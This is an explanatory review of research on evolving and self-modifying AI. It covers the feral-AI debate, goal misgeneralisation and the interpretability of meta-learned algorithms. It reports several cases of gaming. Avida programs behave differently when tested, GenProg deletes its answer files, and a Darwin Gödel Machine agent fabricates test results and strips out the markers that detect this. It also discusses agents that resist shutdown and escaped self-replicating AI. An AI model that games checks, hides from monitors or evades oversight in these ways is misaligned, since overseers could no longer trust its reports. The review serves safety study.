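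If AI started copying itself in the wild, attempts to remove it could make matters worse. Müller and colleagues compare this to antibiotics, which kill most bacteria and leave the resistant ones to multiply. Suppose an escaped program has a million copies, 100 of which happen to hide well, and each security sweep deletes 99% of the ordinary copies but only half of those that hide. After three sweeps, most of the remaining copies would be ones that hide, and these could then multiply.

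| Sweeps | Ordinary copies | Copies that hide well | Share that hide well |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 999,900 | 100 | 0.01% |
| 1 | 9,999 | 50 | 0.5% |
| 2 | 100 | 25 | 20% |
| 3 | 1 | 12 or 13 | 93% |

Three sweeps have removed almost every copy of the program. But if the remaining copies have time to multiply, nearly all of the next million will be hard to find.

In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry agrees that feral AI would be very hard to eradicate, noting that people have eradicated only one infectious disease, smallpox. But he does not expect feral AI to end the world, because hackers and antivirus companies have competed for decades without a catastrophe, and parasites rarely wipe out their hosts. He thinks well-behaved AI could help hunt down feral AI. The comparison with parasites is the weakest part of his argument, because a parasite usually needs a living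 host, whereas an AI might need only computers and electricity.

A commenter under Boudry's essay sees another reason for hope in feral dogs, which are still friendlier than wolves because of generations of breeding. Feral AI might likewise keep some of its docility. Biologists have found that domestication can leave animals and plants less able to thrive in nature, although many have gone feral successfully, as *Getting Back to Nature* points out. Any such protection would probably weaken over the generations, and Hendrycks thinks AI could pass through millions of generations in a human lifetime.

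Müller and colleagues propose that people should keep complete, centralised control over how AI is copied. They also want regulators to treat variants of a model as genetic material, and to change the selection pressures so that they don't favour deception. Complete control would be difficult where anyone can download a model and modify it. In a passage that Boudry quotes, they say that this "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology", because users, hobbyists and competitors all affect which versions spread. Boudry answers that selection by many people is still breeding. Medieval farmers had no central plan for their crops, and their varied tastes led them to breed plants for different traits. Similar variety among the people who select AI makes it less likely that all AI will evolve in the same bad direction, but it does not stop one irresponsible breeder from releasing something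 that can spread without further help.

### A test case

The two sides disagree about the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which coding agents write modified copies of themselves. Müller and colleagues see it as "edging closer" to an ecosystem, because its exploration is open-ended and the agents improve their own ability to write code. Boudry sees it as ordinary breeding, because people chose the coding tests, and scores on those tests largely determine which agents have offspring.

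Under the definitions that both sides use, Boudry is right. A comparison with other cases makes this clearer.

| Case | What decides which variants do well | Who controls copying |
|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Tests that people chose | People, through the search program |
| POET | A scoring rule that people wrote, on courses that the search invents | People, through the search program |
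| Models that anyone can download | The varied aims of many users | Anyone who has a copy |
| Tierra | Competition for memory and processing time | The programs, inside a closed system |
| An agent that escapes and copies itself | Survival | The agent |

Tierra falls between the two scenarios because its owners can switch it off at any time but do not decide what it favours. An open-ended search for general AI could be similar, especially if researchers recreated the brutal competition that Clune described. Boudry and Friederich discuss a thought experiment by the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, in which millions of robots inside a walled park fight for control of a factory, and the winners produce more robots. They agree that such a contest would probably produce agents that resist being switched off. The wall would no longer protect people if somebody let the winners out because they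 were useful.

Even if the Darwin Gödel Machine counts as breeding, it selects for coding ability, which could help an agent get around its restrictions. In a side experiment, one agent did game its test. In preliminary experiments with the system's successor, agents also rewrite the rule for choosing parents, which gives them a little of the control a breeder would have.

### The exchange in *PNAS*

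Boudry then published a commentary in *PNAS*, writing that the authors had "overstated" how close AI is to a dangerous Darwinian regime. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry replied in *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026) that nobody can be very confident about the timing, because AI companies are secretive and progress may speed up further progress. They think governments should act before the danger is certain, because the possible harms include the collapse of society.

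Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, objects that this kind of precaution ignores what people lose by doing without a technology. He blames excessive caution about nuclear power for tens of thousands of early deaths from fossil fuel pollution in the air, but accepts that catastrophic and irreversible risks may need a stricter rule. His objection applies only weakly to the measure Müller and colleagues most want, because people would lose very little if nobody released self-replicating agents, and Boudry also supports a ban.

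Müller and colleagues argue that people will be able to judge complex AI only by its "phenotype", meaning its visible behaviour. An agent could behave well in every test and still fail catastrophically in a rare situation the tests did not include. Boudry answers that breeders have nearly always worked this way, choosing dogs by their appearance and behaviour without understanding their genes. But a badly bred dog can do only limited harm, and the breeder can stop breeding from it, whereas a fault in a widely copied AI could appear in thousands of places at once. Selecting by behaviour has worked well enough when mistakes were small, but that gives little reassurance about cases where a single mistake could be disastrous.

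They also disagree about deception. Müller and colleagues fear that AI could use it to gain power over people, and eventually the freedom to copy itself. Boudry thinks that language models only appear to deceive, because they imitate the people whose writing they learned from. A moth with false eyes on its wings benefits because the trick helps spread its genes. He argues that a chatbot gains nothing, because its future does not depend on whether anyone believes it. That may be true of a single conversation after release, but in training, an answer that fools its raters earns a reward, which makes similar answers more likely. Hendrycks had already noted that developers reward models for what people *think* is true.

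Müller and colleagues add that AI systems have already copied themselves without authorisation in experiments, though they acknowledge that this ability did not come from evolution. They think it could still make an ecosystem scenario possible.

Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but too vague for regulators. They would have assessors look for five properties:

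- the ability to create new copies or instances
- prompts, memories, tools or code that persist from one version to the next
- a way of producing variation, such as self-modification
- selection pressure, whether from benchmarks, the market or survival
- access to the outside world, for example through a browser, a command line or cloud computing.

Developers of powerful agents would also have to record each agent's ancestry. Before releasing an agent, they would have to show, for instance, that it cannot acquire computing power by itself and that they can shut it down.

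The Darwin Gödel Machine arguably has all five properties in some form, since its agents can modify copies of themselves and run commands, although people set its tests and control its copying. The checklist therefore identifies systems that could evolve without people, even if they don't yet. This makes it a reasonable early warning, but regulators would still need to decide how much of each property is too much. Rana and Singh call for measurable thresholds, but those they list are bans and required safeguards, with no numbers attached.

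### What remains in dispute

Boudry and the *PNAS* paper agree that blind selection among self-copying agents would probably produce selfish ones, that human control over copying makes this less likely, and that nobody should release such agents into the wild. Unlike both, Hendrycks considers competition between companies to be natural selection already, even while people choose which systems to copy.

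Boudry and the *PNAS* paper still differ on how near an ecosystem scenario is, and on whether selecting for intelligence weakens control even when people remain the breeders. The second question matters more for open-ended meta-learning because it arises even in a search that never leaves the laboratory. Researchers could begin to test it by checking whether the later, more capable agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine's archive are harder to restrict or correct than their ancestors.

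## Do agents found by search pursue something other than the selection criterion?

Much of the debate has relied on comparisons with evolution and breeding, but researchers have also run experiments in which search or training produced agents that did something nobody wanted. These agents go wrong in two ways that are easy to confuse. Some game a poorly chosen selection criterion, as in Socher's example of the customer satisfaction score. Others have misgeneralised goals, meaning they learned to pursue a proxy, which can happen even if the criterion is good.

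An agent's score usually shows whether it is gaming its selection criterion or has learned the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) points out that an agent that games its criterion still scores well on it. Once its setting changes, an agent with the wrong goal still acts competently but scores badly. A better criterion can stop the gaming, but it does not help if the agent learned the wrong goal from a good criterion.

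### Evolved programs that beat their tests

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 stories from researchers whose evolving programs surprised them. One is about GenProg, which repairs faulty software by evolving changes to its code. In one experiment, the score depended on how closely a program's output matched the correct answers, which the researchers had stored in files. One candidate deleted the files, so the scoring program had nothing to compare against and gave every candidate full marks, although the programs were still broken.

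A more worrying case comes from Avida, a computer world similar to Tierra, in which programs copy themselves faster if they perform certain tasks. The computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to stop copying speeds from rising. Whenever a mutant appeared, the system moved it to a separate test environment and deleted it if it copied itself faster than its parent. Speeds stayed level for a while and then began to rise. Ofria found that the test always supplied the same inputs, and that the programs had evolved to recognise them and stop copying themselves until the test was over.

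Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the main environment, but speeds still rose. The programs had begun to perform the useful tasks only some of the time. If a program performs a task with probability $p$, it passes the test with probability $1-p$ and afterwards benefits with probability $p$. The chance of both is

$$p(1-p)$$

which is highest, at 25%, when $p$ is one half. A program that always did the task would never pass, and one that never did it would gain nothing. Ofria finally solved the problem by tracking copying rates along each line of descent in the main environment and deleting any program that would have outpaced its ancestors.

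The programs in Avida that behaved differently under test left more copies, though they had no understanding that they were being tested. Selection alone can therefore produce behaviour that looks like deception. Likewise, any outer search that discards agents when a check catches them favours agents that the check misses.

Lehman and colleagues also describe networks that were supposed to learn during their lives which objects were safe to eat. The researchers changed the safe objects at random in every generation so that evolution could not build the answers in. The best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of what they sensed. Food and poison always alternated, so a network could do well by eating every other object. The researchers had wanted networks that learned, but their selection criterion did not require learning. The strategy stopped working when they randomised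 the order.

In all three cases, the programs did well on the test they faced, so they were gaming it. The stories are weak evidence of how often gaming happens, because the collection's editors chose them from 90 submissions for being surprising. The collection also leaves out any case that the experimenters never noticed.

### An outer loop that exposed a hidden incentive

Adding an outer search can change what a learner does even if the measure of success stays the same. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, introduce the problem with a news recommender judged by how well it predicts clicks. The recommender can improve by learning more about its readers or by changing them, for example by driving away those whose clicks are hard to predict. They use "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean a change in the data that the algorithm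 itself causes.

A learner has an incentive to cause such a change whenever the change would raise its score. But a learner that considers only immediate results will not act on the incentive if the score would rise only later. Krueger and colleagues call such an incentive hidden, and built two very simple tests to see what would reveal it.

One test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. It receives these rewards:

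| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| **Defected last round** | −1/2 | −1 |
| **Cooperated last round** | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by a whole point. An agent that always defects averages −1/2, compared with 0 for one that always cooperates. The experimenters counted cooperation as failure in this test because they didn't want learners to act now to increase later rewards. They gave each agent a learning rule that used only the current reward. Without an outer loop, the agents almost always learned to defect.

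Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, an evolutionary outer loop that trains many agents in parallel. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Agents were ranked only by their reward in the last round of each interval. In large populations, the agents now often learned to cooperate. This failure was more common with larger populations and shorter intervals.

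Part of the explanation is that the outer loop judges agents after they have lived with the results of their earlier choices. But agents cooperated even when the outer loop stepped in after every round. Krueger and colleagues explain this using five agents that do no learning of their own. All five have been cooperating when Agent 1 switches to defecting. The payoffs then work out as follows, if the outer loop copies the best agent over the worst after each round:

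| Round | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agents 3 to 5 | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, 1/2 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 1 over Agent 2 |
| 2 | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, 1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | Agent 2 over Agent 1 |
| 3 | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | A cooperator over Agent 1 |
| 4 | Cooperates, −1 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | A cooperator over Agent 1 |
| 5 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | A cooperator over Agent 2 |

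Defecting pays for a single round. After that, the defectors suffer from their own previous moves, and the outer loop replaces them.

The other test asks a learner to predict two random numbers. Both average zero, so zero is the best prediction for each. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, the other stops varying on the next step and becomes easy to predict. Predicting just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error and removes the other number's variance, $\sigma^2$. In the long run this pays if

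$$\sigma^2 > 0.25$$

Ordinary learners ignored the opportunity, while learners with the outer loop often took it.

A learning algorithm can reveal a hidden incentive even without an outer loop. Krueger and colleagues also tried Q-learning on its own, which estimates the value of each choice from past rewards. In 10 of 30 runs the agent mostly cooperated. Since it usually repeated its last move, most of its experience of cooperating came just after it had cooperated, when the reward was higher. This happened only from specially chosen starting conditions.

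The proposed fix, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment after every step. A learner that cooperates then benefits whichever learner arrives next and gains nothing itself. In both tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level seen without an outer loop, except in small populations with short intervals between selections. With 10 learners and selection after every round, agents still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

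Context swapping failed in a more realistic simulation of a news recommender. In this simulation, showing readers a type of article made them more interested in it, and readers who disliked the top article used the service less. Adding the outer loop made predictions accurate sooner, but it also made the readership and its tastes change faster. Among recommenders that were more than 60% accurate, those with the outer loop changed their readers more than equally accurate ones without it. Context swapping had no noticeable effect on these changes, and Krueger and colleagues think this is because the copies of the simulation become so different that each needs different recommendations.

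This is again gaming, because the learners achieved the accuracy that the outer loop rewarded. It also differs from the human case that worries Yudkowsky and Soares, in which people drifted away from what evolution selected for. Here the outer loop pulled short-sighted learners towards its criterion. An engineer who makes an inner learner safe by limiting what it optimises for therefore cannot assume that the limit will survive an outer search in which breaking it raises the score.

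The experimenters deliberately built the incentive into these environments, and each agent in the prisoner's dilemma had only one adjustable number. Population-based training also copies what the learners have learned, so it can select a behaviour directly. A search that could change only the learning rule would have less control over behaviour.

### Learning the wrong goal

The clearest examples of agents pursuing a different goal come from simple video games. Langosco and colleagues trained agents on CoinRun, where a character starts at the left of a level, avoids obstacles and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the far right. When the researchers put it in random places, the agents still avoided the obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

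The agents could have been heading for the wall at the end rather than simply running right, so Langosco and colleagues made a wall that agents could pass through. Agents kept going in all 114 cases in which they reached it. The training method used an "actor" that chooses moves and a "critic" that estimates future reward. The critic gave its highest values to positions next to the wall, so the actor had learned a proxy that did not match the critic that helped train it.

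Agents trained in other games learned other proxies. One trained in mazes where the cheese was always in the top right corner, and it later went to that corner when the cheese was elsewhere. Another earned points only for opening chests, each of which needed a key. It trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where collecting every key made sense. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it still went out of its way to collect keys it could not use. A third learned to reach a yellow line and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, although its training had not distinguished colour from shape.

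Varied training helped more in some games than in others. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. In the cheese maze, agents kept using the corner as a proxy until the cheese had appeared across a fairly large region, so an agent can keep using a proxy that has already failed in training.

Langosco and colleagues needed to distinguish a competent agent with the wrong goal from a confused one before they could say that these agents had goals. They proposed testing whether a goal or a fixed routine better explains the agent's path. In a small grid world, a path towards the goal's old location had a 99.99% probability of coming from a goal-directed agent, while the path of an agent that got lost when it started somewhere new had a 7% probability. The calculation is impractical for large environments.

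Langosco and colleagues write that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimisation, because an agent can run to the right without searching through plans. The experiments also had no outer search over learning systems, since a single training process adjusted each network. They therefore show that agents can acquire the wrong goal without the two-level arrangement that Pope considers so important in evolution.

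Later work suggests a remedy that suits open-ended search. Suppose a small share $\alpha$ of CoinRun levels have a coin that an agent running right will miss. The agent loses only $10\alpha$ points on average, or 0.2 if $\alpha$ is 2%, so ordinary training has little reason to correct it. An alternative is to look at regret, which is how far an agent falls short of the best possible score $S^*(w)$ in a world $w$, and to choose the behaviour $\pi$ that keeps the worst case small:

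$$\min_\pi \max_w \; [\,S^*(w) - S(\pi, w)\,]$$

The regret in a level with a moved coin is 10 points, however rare such levels are. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that goals can misgeneralise when training approximately maximises the average score, but not when it approximately minimises the worst expected regret. In grid-world experiments, methods that pick training levels by regret were more robust than ordinary training, though they did not always find the ideal behaviour. Like POET, these methods adapt the training worlds to the agent. They can help only if the search can generate worlds in which the proxy fails.

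In large language models, it is harder to tell whether the model learned an unintended goal or the training criterion was wrong. InstructGPT, an early model that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, gave competent answers to questions its developers had not meant it to answer, such as how to commit crimes. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) discusses a conjecture that the model had learned to be helpful in general, when the intended goal was narrower. But its training may also have rewarded that kind of help, in which case the criterion was at fault.

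### The coding agent that removed a detector

The Darwin Gödel Machine provides a more recent case of gaming. The language model inside its coding agents sometimes claimed to have run tests when it had not, and made up the results. Sakana AI, which helped build the system, reports in *The Darwin Gödel Machine* that the agent later read the invented results and treated its code as tested.

Zhang and colleagues ran a separate search to see whether the system could fix this. They scored each agent on three coding tasks, with up to 2 points per task for making no false claims and actually using its tools. The agent's code recorded a special marker whenever the model used a tool. The scoring program checked the model's own writing for these markers, because a marker there would show that the model was imitating a tool. Zhang and colleagues hid the scoring code from the agents during self-modification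 because they had found that agents gamed the score more often when they could see it.

In 150 rounds, the best honest agent reached an average score of 1.67. Another agent got a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications in its line of descent. It still made false claims, but it had removed the markers that the scoring program used to detect them, despite an instruction to leave the markers alone.

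People noticed the cheating because the system records every agent's ancestry and each change to its code. Sakana AI says this made the problem easy to detect, but more work is needed to prevent such cheating. Detection depended on somebody reading the changes. The search itself ranked the agent that cheated above the best agent that didn't cheat.

It is less clear whether the model meant to cheat. The change replaced the markers with a tidier record format, which a programmer might do without thinking about the detector. The search would favour the change whatever the reason. The case is strong evidence that an outer search can select against its own safety check, but weak evidence about what the model inside the agent was trying to do.

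### Agents that become less safe as they improve

Many AI agents now change themselves after release, usually without a large evolutionary search. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) use "misevolution" for cases where such changes lead to unintended harm. They tested changes to an agent's model weights, memory, tools, and workflow (how it orders and combines steps).

Three of the routes let us compare the same system before and after. The figures for weights come from SEAgent, which learns to use a computer by setting itself harder tasks. *A Cross-Scenario Survey and Analysis of Self-Evolving Multimodal Agents* (2026) also reports these figures. The other two rows show how often agents carried out harmful coding requests.

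| Route | Unsafe before | Unsafe after | After a simple fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | 39.5% | 55.3% | Not tested on this agent |
| Memory | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Workflow | 54.4% | 83.1% | 77.5% |

After three rounds of collecting strategies from ordinary programming problems, the memory agent refused 54.4% of harmful requests, down from 99.4%. Its rate of successful harm rose by less, because it often neither refused nor succeeded. To fix this, Shao and colleagues told the agent that its memories were for reference only. To address safety loss from weight changes, they gave a different model extra safety training, but its rate of safe answers rose only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its rate before the weights changed.

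The workflow result is the closest to an outer search. A program tried different workflows over 20 rounds and kept what worked best on harmless coding tasks. The winner wrote three answers and combined them into one. Given a harmful request, the combining step tended to favor the most detailed answer, which could be the most harmful. Adding a safety reminder to that step helped slightly.

In the tool tests, agents made a tool for a harmless job and then reused it where security mattered. Across eight models, an average of 65.5% of these reuses were unsafe, ranging from 56% to 76%. Agents also had to decide whether to adopt public software in which the researchers had hidden malicious code. The best of six models refused this software only 7.3% of the time, though asking it to check for safety first raised the rate to 69%. These figures show how careless the agents were but don't measure how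 much worse they had become.

Most of this reflects the loss of earlier safety training rather than gaming or a new goal. Developers had trained the original models to refuse harmful requests, and later changes aimed only at usefulness eroded that training. One experiment comes closer to showing a learned proxy. Shao and colleagues gave agents memories of past cases in which a shortcut, such as offering a refund, had earned good ratings. Several leading models then chose actions that harmed a customer or the company in more than 60% of cases, and never did so without the memories. In a simulation of 100 customer conversations, the agent behaved steadily until it granted one unreasonable refund and got a high rating, and its safety collapsed soon afterwards. Shao and colleagues wrote the memories for the main test by hand, so its figures do not show how often an agent would collect such memories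 by itself.

### How well the result has held up

Research from 2026 supports the main finding but suggests that the effect may be smaller than in the most striking results. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents built on seven models after they had gathered memories from harmless tasks only. All seven then carried out more harmful requests on all three safety tests. On a web browsing test, for example, the rate rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

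A longer prompt can also make a model less reliable, so Zhao and colleagues replaced the memories with extra instructions of the same length. In one version of the experiment, GPT-4o reached 51% with memories but only 38% with the extra instructions, so the content of the memories was responsible for the difference. The memories mostly described how to get things done, which seems to have made the agents readier to act. But in up to 39% of the failures examined for a given model, the memories had mainly fixed formatting problems that previously stopped the agent from finishing, so that part of the increase reflects greater competence rather than greater willingness. Remembering past refusals reduced the harm but also made agents refuse harmless requests.

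*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared personal assistants that could rewrite their own instructions, memory procedures or tools with copies that could not. One assistant, for example, wrote itself a tool that hid private details only if asked to. In the final set of 720 tests, the self-modifying assistants completed 47.2% of tasks, compared with 35.7% for the fixed ones, but they failed on safety 316 times, while the fixed ones never did.

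That zero is misleading, because the researchers had searched for tests that the fixed assistants would pass and the changing ones would fail. Over all 3,435 candidate tests, the changing assistants failed 32% of the time and the fixed ones 24%. Only the changing assistant failed in 514 tests, and only the fixed one failed in 242. This difference is far too large to be chance, but 8 percentage points may still overstate the true gap, since the search revised the tests to expose failures in the changing assistants.

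*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment with hyperagents, the successors to the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which Roesner and Kohno added misleading tasks to the benchmark. The meta agent, which does the rewriting, responded by writing a standing instruction to skip a security check on web connections. Later agents inherited the instruction and wrote insecure code for harmless tasks, even after the search had continued on a clean benchmark. If the clean benchmark never penalised insecure code, selection would not have favoured removing the instruction.

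This resembles a goal that persists after the criterion that produced it no longer applies, as the human taste for sugar has, more than any other result from present systems does. But this was a plain-text instruction that a person could read and delete.

### Which of these agents were inner learners?

Few of these experiments have both an outer search and agents that learn as they run.

| Experiment | Outer search? | Does the agent learn as it runs? | Failure |
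|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg and Avida | Yes | No | Gaming |
| Food and poison networks | Yes | Barely, though the researchers wanted it to | Gaming |
| Krueger and colleagues | Yes | Yes, by a rule that people wrote | Gaming |
| CoinRun and the mazes | No | No, once training ends | Wrong goal |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Yes | Only within a task, with frozen weights | Gaming |
| Agents with growing memories | No | Yes | Mostly eroded safety |

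There is good evidence that outer searches exploit flaws in their selection criteria and that trained agents can learn the wrong goal. But none of these experiments shows a search producing a learner that uses a learning procedure nobody wrote and competently pursues the wrong goal in a new environment. Krueger and colleagues come closest, but their outer loop adjusted and copied learners whose learning rule people had written.

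Researchers could test for this with existing methods. They could use an outer search to train recurrent networks that have to work out what earns points in each new game, keeping the coin on the right throughout the search and moving it afterward. The agents in CoinRun could not correct themselves because their learning had stopped. A network that was still learning might learn that running right no longer earned points and start looking for the coin, or it might use what it learned to get to the right-hand wall faster.

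## Can people understand and check a learning algorithm that a search discovered?

A learning procedure that nobody wrote determines whether a network that is still learning looks for the coin or just reaches the wall faster. Before trusting such a network, people could try to read the procedure or test what it does. Clune expected the products of a search to be harder to understand than hand-built systems, but the difficulty depends largely on the product's form. A search can produce a formula or a program, a network that updates other networks, or a network that learns through changes in its own activity. Researchers have had some success in understanding each of these, mostly in small cases.

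### Rules that people can read

*Evolving Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Co-Reyes, Miao and colleagues, 2021) searched for loss functions, which are formulas whose value an agent tries to reduce as it learns. The search built each formula from at most 20 operations and scored it by training agents with it on simple tasks such as balancing a pole. It tried about 20,000 formulas in three days. It rediscovered temporal-difference learning after starting from random formulas. When it started from DQN, a standard method for training agents to play video games, it found variants that beat DQN, even on Atari games unlike anything in the search.

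One variant, DQNReg, is short enough to analyse by hand. A DQN agent keeps an estimate $Q$ of the reward that an action will eventually bring. It compares this with a target, which is the reward $r$ it has just received plus its best estimate for the next situation, discounted by $\gamma$:

$$\delta = Q(s,a) - \left[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\,\right]$$

DQN minimises $\delta^2$, while DQNReg minimises $\delta^2 + 0.1\,Q(s,a)$. With a fixed target, the minimum is where $2\delta + 0.1 = 0$, so the estimate settles 0.05 below its target. But each target contains a later estimate that is also too low, so in a task that never ends, the total shortfall $b$ satisfies $b = 0.05 + \gamma b$, which gives 5 points when $\gamma = 0.99$.

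Co-Reyes and colleagues explain that this helps because DQN tends to overestimate values by picking the highest of several noisy estimates, and the extra term counteracts this. A reader can also see from the formula, without running the algorithm, where the rule might do badly. The 0.1 does not change with the size of the rewards, so it will matter much more in a game with rewards of hundredths of a point than in one with rewards of hundreds of points.

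Programs can take more work to understand. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) evolved an optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into changes to a network's weights) called Lion, which Google uses in its search advertising system. Their search started from a standard optimiser, AdamW, and inserted, deleted or altered one line at a time. By the end of a search, about 70% of the lines in a program typically had no effect on its output, but software could find and remove them.

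The best program still contained some odd steps. It mixed the current gradient $g$ with a stored value $v$, then mixed the result $m$ with the gradient again, using a weight greater than one:

$$m = 0.101\,g + 0.899\,v, \qquad v_{\text{new}} = -0.109\,g + 1.109\,m$$

The second step looks like a mistake until you substitute the first into it, which gives $v_{\text{new}} \approx 0.003\,g + 0.997\,v$. This is an ordinary, slow-moving average of past gradients. Another step divided $m$ by the square root of $m^2$, a roundabout way of taking its sign. A third calculated a hyperbolic cosine and stored it where the next round would overwrite it. After Chen and colleagues had tidied all this up, Lion was two lines long:

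$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,[\operatorname{sign}(0.9\,m + 0.1\,g) + \lambda\theta], \qquad m \leftarrow 0.99\,m + 0.01\,g$$

Here $m$ is the stored average, $\eta$ sets the step size and $\lambda$ slowly shrinks the weights. They also dropped two steps, a clipping operation and an arcsine, based on tests in which Lion did no worse without them rather than on an understanding of the steps.

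People can therefore see exactly what Lion does, but it is less clear why it works so well. *Evolving Deep Learning Optimizers* (2025) describes a separate search that also found sign-based updates, which suggests that the idea is sound. The paper's explanations for its optimiser's other features are tentative. For example, the evolved optimiser discounts past gradients unusually quickly. An average with a factor of $\beta$ covers roughly $1/(1-\beta)$ steps, so its factor of 0.936 covers about 16 steps, compared with 1,000 for the 0.999 that Adam normally uses. The search trained networks for only 500 steps, so a longer average would have helped little. A person reading the code could not tell whether 0.936 reflects a general truth about learning or the shortness of the test.

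Lion's search had a similar weakness. It scored programs on tasks that ran in less than 20 minutes on one chip, but the target tasks could be more than 10,000 times larger. In about half of 50 searches, programs soon began to get worse on larger tasks even as they improved on the small ones.

Searching for readable programs also takes a lot of computation. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) calls Lion interpretable but leaves this kind of search out of its experiments, because a single run of the search for Lion evaluated 30,000 functions and each evaluation is slower in reinforcement learning. Language models can propose better edits than random ones. In *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, one language-model agent rewrites an optimiser's code, and another rewrites the instructions for both agents. People can read every line of the resulting program, but it includes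 a neural network that adjusts the optimiser as it runs. The code specifies only how to build and train this network, so reading it does not reveal what the network has learned.

### Networks that update other networks

Some searches use a neural network as the whole update rule. In 2020 Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues analyzed how several of these networks work in *Reverse Engineering Learned Optimizers Reveals Known and Novel Mechanisms*. Each was a recurrent network that received the gradient for one weight and calculated how much to change that weight. The researchers had trained the networks on three small problems, including fitting straight-line relationships to data.

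The researchers modelled the optimiser as a system whose internal state $h_t$ is updated at each step by the gradient $g_t$, according to $h_{t+1} = F(h_t, g_t)$, and looked for states that would stay fixed if the gradient were zero. Near such a state, even a complicated network behaves almost like a set of separate quantities that each shrink by a constant factor at every step. If the factor is 0.9, about 35% of a gradient's influence is left after ten steps. Carrying over past gradients in this way is called momentum, a standard technique that keeps weights moving in the direction those gradients favoured. The networks had also learned to limit their response to very large gradients and to change their step size over time, as hand-written optimisers commonly do. One of the networks' methods for adjusting the step size was new to the researchers.

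This was a success because the researchers showed that each behaviour occurred and explained how the networks produced it. However, the three problems were tiny, and the linear description holds only near the resting states, so we cannot use it to predict what such an optimiser would do if very different gradients pushed its state elsewhere.

*Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, published in *Nature* in 2025 by Oh, Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, presents a much more powerful rule. An outer search trained a network that takes an agent's recent experience and sets targets for the agent to learn towards. Besides choosing actions, the agent makes extra predictions whose meaning nobody specified, so the search had to find a use for them. The resulting rule beat hand-designed ones on Atari games and did well on games not used in the search.

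Oh and colleagues examined when the extra predictions changed. The predictions often rose sharply just before the agent received a reward or became more or less certain about what to do, and they held information about the future that ordinary value estimates missed. Changing a later prediction also changed the target for an earlier one, so the rule had learned to base earlier estimates on later ones, as temporal-difference learning does. These findings roughly explain what the predictions are for, but they do not provide a formula to replace the network, and nobody can derive the rule's behaviour in a new setting, as is possible for DQNReg.

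### Learning inside a network's activity

The procedure is hardest to find when a network's weights are fixed and all the learning takes place in its activity. One approach is to choose tasks for which people already know the best possible method. Suppose a network watches a coin whose bias changes from one game to the next, and has to predict each toss. If every bias is equally likely, the best estimate of the chance of heads after $k$ heads in $n$ tosses is

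$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

so after 7 heads in 10 tosses it is two thirds. A program only has to keep two counts to calculate this.

In *Meta-trained Agents Implement Bayes-optimal Agents* (2020), Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues trained recurrent networks on prediction tasks of this kind and on choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts. The networks behaved almost optimally. To compare their inner workings with those of the optimal program, the researchers trained a translator that converted a network's internal state into a state of that program. They then ran the program from that state and found that it behaved approximately as the network would have.

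The networks had therefore stored the right information in a usable form. This is good evidence about what they had learned, but weaker evidence about the steps they used, because many different calculations can keep track of the same two counts. The translator was itself a trained network. The method also needs a known optimal program, which nobody has for most tasks that would justify building general AI.

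In 2023, von Oswald and colleagues came closer to identifying the steps of a learned algorithm in *Uncovering Mesa-optimization Algorithms in Transformers*. Transformers are the networks behind most language models, and their attention layers compare each new input with earlier ones. The researchers trained small transformers to predict sequences that each followed a different simple rule. They found that early layers paired each item with the next, and later layers used the pairs to fit a small predictive model by something close to gradient descent.

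A short calculation shows how attention can do this. Suppose the inner model predicts $y = wx$ and starts with $w = 0$. After it has seen pairs $(x_i, y_i)$, one step of gradient descent on half the squared error, with step size $\eta$, gives $w = \eta \sum_i x_i y_i$. Its prediction for a new input $x$ is then

$$\eta \sum_i y_i\,(x_i x)$$

A simple attention layer can calculate this kind of sum. It multiplies the new input by each earlier one, $x_i x$, to measure how well they match, then adds up the earlier answers weighted by these products. With the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4) and $\eta = 0.2$, the prediction for $x = 3$ is $0.2 \times (6 + 24) = 6$, which is correct.

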